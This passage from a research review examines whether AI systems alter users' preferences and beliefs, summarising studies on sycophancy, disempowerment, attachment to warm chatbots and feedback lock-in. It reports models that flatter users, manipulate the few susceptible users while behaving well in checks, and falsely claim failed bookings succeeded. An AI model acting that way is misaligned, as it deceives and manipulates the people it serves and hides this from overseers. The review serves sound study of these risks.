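Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of preferences. The constraint is that

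Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

*B* is a budget for the whole interaction and δ is a limit for each step.

We can measure Mara's preference as her rating of the farm minus her rating of the city. This is −3 with her city tastes and +4 with her farm tastes, a distance of 7. If δ is 5, the adviser may make her like the farm more but may not give her the full farm tastes. If δ is 7 and each step is a month, the adviser may make the full change, but it uses 7 units of the budget each month it lasts. A budget of 84 would run out after a year. Under this constraint, a lasting love of orchards therefore counts as more influence than a brief obsession, even if the lasting change is the one she would welcome.

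Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far preferences can move from the baseline. The adviser could move Mara's preferences the full permitted distance in one conversation, but could not move them slightly further over ten years.

The formula also compares average preferences, which can hide large changes. Suppose a system has an even chance of moving Mara seven points towards the farm or seven points towards the city. Her average preference does not change, so the measured influence is zero, even though the system is certain to move her seven points. The chess-playing agent exploited a similar gap in a condition that applied only to averages. The dynamic-reward model's definition of influence would detect the change because it compares the full range of possible preferences.

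The constraints are more useful together than separately. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so if Mara were thoroughly persuaded, the change in her preferences would pass. Bounded influence could prevent the persuasion from going that far. Epistemic integrity could rule out an adviser who lied about the winters, even if the lies moved her preferences only a little.

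This approach still depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one varies. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor for an educational system. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. If a woman's upbringing taught her to obey her husband, strict limits on influence would help preserve what she was taught. Someone has to decide when a person's present course deserves this protection and how much conflict, regret and influence to tolerate.

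Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave open how to represent the layers of preference, measure distances between them, estimate errors in belief and set the limits. A system can't observe θₜ directly, so it would have to infer it from what a person does and says. Estimating Δ(*t*) also requires knowing how the person's preferences would have developed under the baseline policy. Nobody can observe this for one person, but researchers can estimate an average effect by randomly assigning similar people to different systems and comparing their judgements afterwards.

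## Evidence that systems change the judgements used to rate them

Few studies have compared a system's users with similar people who used something else or nothing. Even a clear difference between the groups may mean that users' preferences changed, that only their beliefs changed, for example about who started a quarrel, or that they simply rated the system highly, which people can do whether or not it has changed them.

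### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then randomly split the 1,661 who named less than $102 into a group they paid to leave and a control group that kept its accounts.

The people who left Facebook spent less time online and more time with family and friends, but also more watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the four weeks, they still used Facebook less than the control group and put a lower price on access to it.

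Economists use that price to estimate what a free service is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a million users would each want $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. The usual method would value those four weeks at $100 million. If the same people would accept $80 after a month away, the estimate would drop to $80 million, although Facebook hasn't changed. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate what users gain.

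Whether the lower price is the better measure of Facebook's value depends on why the price fell. People may have expected to miss Facebook badly and found that they didn't, in which case the experiment corrected a belief and the later price is more accurate by the standards they had all along. But four weeks away may also have broken a habit. In that case, using Facebook makes people want it more and staying away makes them want it less, so neither price is a neutral measure of its value. A price alone can't distinguish these explanations. The rise in well-being gives some support to the lower price, since that measure doesn't depend on what anyone would pay.

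The experiment therefore shows that people's valuations changed, but not whether changes in their beliefs or preferences were responsible. It also excluded everyone who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, who may be the people whose attachment to it is hardest to change.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A chatbot can affect a judgement within minutes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them. They gave eleven widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was at fault. The members had blamed the writer of every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average.

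Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person the forum had blamed. They then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic model relative to the other.

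| | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In the live conversations, the first effect was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the second was about half a point. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

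This is good evidence of a changed belief and a more favourable rating, but not of a changed preference. Someone who wants to treat her friends fairly, and now believes that she did, has less reason to apologise even though she values fairness and friendship as much as before.

Everyone in the live experiment talked to a model, so we can't tell which model caused the difference. The sycophantic one may have made people more stubborn, or the non-sycophantic one may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been after thinking it over alone. The second explanation may account for part of the difference, because the non-sycophantic model was more likely to mention the other person and their point of view. A third group who reflected on their quarrel without a model would have helped settle this.

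Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the conversation, as companies often do, so participants did not yet know whether their friend would forgive them or stop calling. They gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to make peace.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and summarise the patterns, so that nobody had to read users' messages. They were looking for "disempowerment", by which they mean a conversation leading someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that isn't really her own, or act against her values.

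A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user who asks Claude what to say to her boyfriend, and sends whatever it writes, might be acting against her values or might be happy with the wording. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

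Signs that someone had actually been disempowered were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and to have acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018 per cent). The researchers found no case that week of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had apparently acted against their values or made a judgement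 that wasn't their own.

Some of those users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and came back upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted conspiracy theories mostly kept believing them, in some cases after losing money or ending relationships.

We can't conclude from the ratings that users approve at first and regret it later. The classifier identified people who had acted against their values largely by looking for regret in the conversation, so their low ratings are to be expected. A woman who liked the message Claude wrote, sent it, and regretted it a week later without telling Claude would count as a satisfied user. The researchers would have needed two ratings from the same person at different times to measure a change from approval to regret.

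Each thumbs up or down also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. The study therefore shows favourable ratings and, in some cases, a changed belief. It doesn't show that Claude changed anyone's preferences, which single conversations could hardly show. Sharma and colleagues compare the problem to that of people who lose themselves in a relationship and only notice years later.

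The share of rated conversations with signs of disempowerment or the potential for it rose during the period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say how much of this rise came from new models, from users confiding more, or from a change in who leaves ratings.

### Training on approval

If users reward conversations like these, a model trained on their ratings might learn to produce more of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, is an early demonstration. They trained language models to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models, in tasks such as therapy-style conversations and booking travel. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

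Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check of typical conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers also used another model to filter out bad conversations during training, which helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

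The experiment shows what a system can learn in training if some of the people giving feedback reward manipulation. It can't show how easily real people are manipulated, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This account describes the model's behaviour in a single failure. It is not experimental evidence, and it does not address whether users changed.

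Sharma and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the preference models that developers use to score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as requests to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best reply from increasingly large sets of these. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew.

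The share of disempowering replies hardly changed in either direction. This is less alarming than the users' ratings would suggest, but it also means that the preference model did little to discourage such replies, even though better ones were usually available. The test used invented prompts and a single round of selection, so full training could produce a different result.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

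All the studies of chatbots so far measured people's reactions at about the time of the conversation. A month of daily use could have other effects. Psychologists distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may want something more and more while enjoying it less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can separate the two. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. To make each version, they added or subtracted a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. This let them adjust the trait by degrees, like the dose in a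 drug trial, and users couldn't easily undo it by telling the model to behave differently.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also chose at random whether each person would discuss personal matters or government policy.

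After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people growing to like the cold ones. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

As a measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warm versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the model, and this decline was also faster with the warmer versions. Participants who had used warm models became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their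 psychological or social health.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that a system changed what people want. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people already prone to attachment chose the warmer models, and participants' wanting increased while their pleasure declined. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and it happened with the cold versions too, so some of it may have been sadness at the end of a daily routine. Intending to seek out AI companions is also weaker evidence than actually doing so. Participants' beliefs also changed, including their views about whether AI systems are conscious.

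If wanting and liking separate in this way, what a developer builds depends on which one it measures. A company that counts how often people return may favour a warm model, while one that asks how much they enjoyed the twentieth conversation would see only a small advantage for that model. A company that relies on first impressions would see an advantage almost three times as large as the one left after a month. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about the short-term ratings developers commonly use in training.

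Enjoyment and attachment both peaked with moderately warm versions. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than the unmodified Llama.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports another four-week trial, in which 981 people were randomly assigned to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

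### Answers that change on their own

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them, as participants in the kidney-allocation study did within about two weeks. If an adviser's users reverse 15 per cent of their answers, the adviser may have had no effect, since that rate is within the range the study found without any adviser.

This instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how consistently they answered the repeated questions and by how similar their apparent decision rules were across sessions. They trained several models to predict each person's choices. A neural network trained on a participant's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers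 did worse overall, and its error rate differed by 5 percentage points between the two groups.

Part of that difference is unsurprising, because random answers are hard to predict. But they should be no harder to predict next week than tomorrow. In three of the four comparisons, the network's predictions for the least stable group got worse as more time passed since its training. This suggests that some of these people were really changing how they decided, and that a model of someone's moral preferences can go out of date within days.

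The facts about the patients stayed the same, so new information about them can't explain why the answers changed. But the answers alone can't show whether people's preferences had changed.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

Influence on individuals can add up, because the next generation of models learns partly from what people wrote after using the last one. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which models pick up people's beliefs from training data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. The researchers suggest that this loop entrenches existing beliefs and values, including false ones, and makes people's ideas less diverse.

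Suppose everyone in a town thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 2. A model trained on their writing gives the same odds. If each person treats the model's answer as independent evidence, they multiply their odds by 3/2, reach 9 to 4, and now think the claim 69 per cent likely. If they then consult a new model trained on their updated views, they reach 84 per cent, and another round takes them to 96 per cent, although nobody has found any new evidence.

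Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in simulations and on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. They found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The drop fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users, or existing users may give it different work. The study also had no comparable group of people who kept using the old version. People can ask a chatbot about fewer things without holding a narrower range of views, so the data don't establish a change in anyone's beliefs, let alone their preferences.

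*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explores a related loop with a mathematical model and no human data. Let *V* be a person's values, *M* her assistant's picture of them, and *E* the values that would best suit current social conditions. If we leave out random variation and the influence of friends, each step changes the first two as follows:

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ + α(*M*ₜ − *V*ₜ) + *w*(*E*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

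*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + λ(*V*ₜ − *M*ₜ).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, *w* is how fast she learns from the world around her, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. Since *M* is built from her past values, the assistant pulls her towards who she used to be. If social conditions move steadily by *v* at each step, she ends up behind them by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

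Suppose *v* is 1 and *w* is 0.5. Without an assistant, she trails by 2. With an assistant for which α is 0.4 and λ is 0.1, she trails by 10. If the assistant updates four times as fast, she trails by 4, which is still twice as far as without it.

The conclusion follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their old values, and nobody has measured how strong that pull is. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. The experiment shows that such influence is possible, but it didn't measure α over years of use. The paper's model also treats falling behind social conditions as a loss of utility, although the paper grants that resisting a social change is sometimes right.

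### What a convincing test needs

To show that a system changed people's preferences, a study needs a control group, measurements before and after, and a delay before the last measurement. The researchers also need to tell participants about the influence and check whether their preferences persist. The studies above have some of these features.

| Study | Compared with | Measured beforehand | Measured after a delay |
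|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | People who kept Facebook | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, own quarrels | People who talked to a less agreeable model | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Other conversations, not chosen at random | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | People with colder models, and people with one conversation | Partly | Yes |
| Keswani and colleagues | Nobody, since there was no intervention | Yes | Yes, within two weeks |

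To test whether Mara's adviser changes what people want, we could recruit city dwellers who are thinking about moving and randomly assign them to get the adviser, a plain list of the same facts about farm life, or nothing. Comparing the adviser with the list would show what persuasion adds to information, and comparing the list with nothing would show the effect of the information alone.

The groups would have to be large, because some people change their answers even without the adviser. If 15 per cent of the control group reverse their preference and the adviser raises this to 20 per cent, we would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The effect is harder to detect if the adviser targets a few vulnerable people. If it changes everyone in a susceptible 2 per cent and nobody else, the rate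 rises only from 15 to 16.7 per cent, and we would need about 7,200 people in each group. We could use smaller groups if we worked out beforehand who is likely to be susceptible and recruited more of them.

Before the adviser says anything, we should ask participants what they believe about farm life, how they rate each kind of life, and how they are willing to be persuaded. Their answers to the last question would give us a standard for judging the adviser that it couldn't have influenced. But asking can affect what people want. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options, and that choosing something can make them value it more. We could test for this by giving the first questionnaire to a random half of each group. If that half answers differently at the end from the half who didn't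 receive it, the questionnaire itself had an effect.

The delay shows whether a change lasts once the novelty has gone, as some changes do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Participants shouldn't use the adviser during the delay, or we would be measuring its continued influence. We should also question them before anyone moves, because after two years on a farm a person's tastes would reflect both the farm and the adviser, and the test couldn't separate the two effects.

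Finally, we would correct anything false the adviser had said and ask participants for their preferences again. We would then explain how the adviser had tried to persuade them and ask once more. The step after which their preferences returned to those of the control group would suggest what had changed.

| When the difference from the control group disappears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| During the delay | A passing mood or the novelty of the conversation |
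| When we correct false claims | A changed belief |
| When we explain how the adviser persuaded them | A preference that depended on not knowing where it came from |
| It doesn't disappear | A lasting change of preference |

These interpretations aren't certain. People may reject a preference just because they resent having been steered, so we would need to give a similar explanation to the group that received the plain list. Someone may also have forgotten the false claim that first interested her in farms but kept the interest, which by then would be a real preference despite how it began.

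Ethics committees would probably not let researchers persuade hundreds of people to move to farms. Researchers would have to study preferences that can be changed with little harm, such as tastes in music or news topics, and the results might not apply to choices like Mara's.
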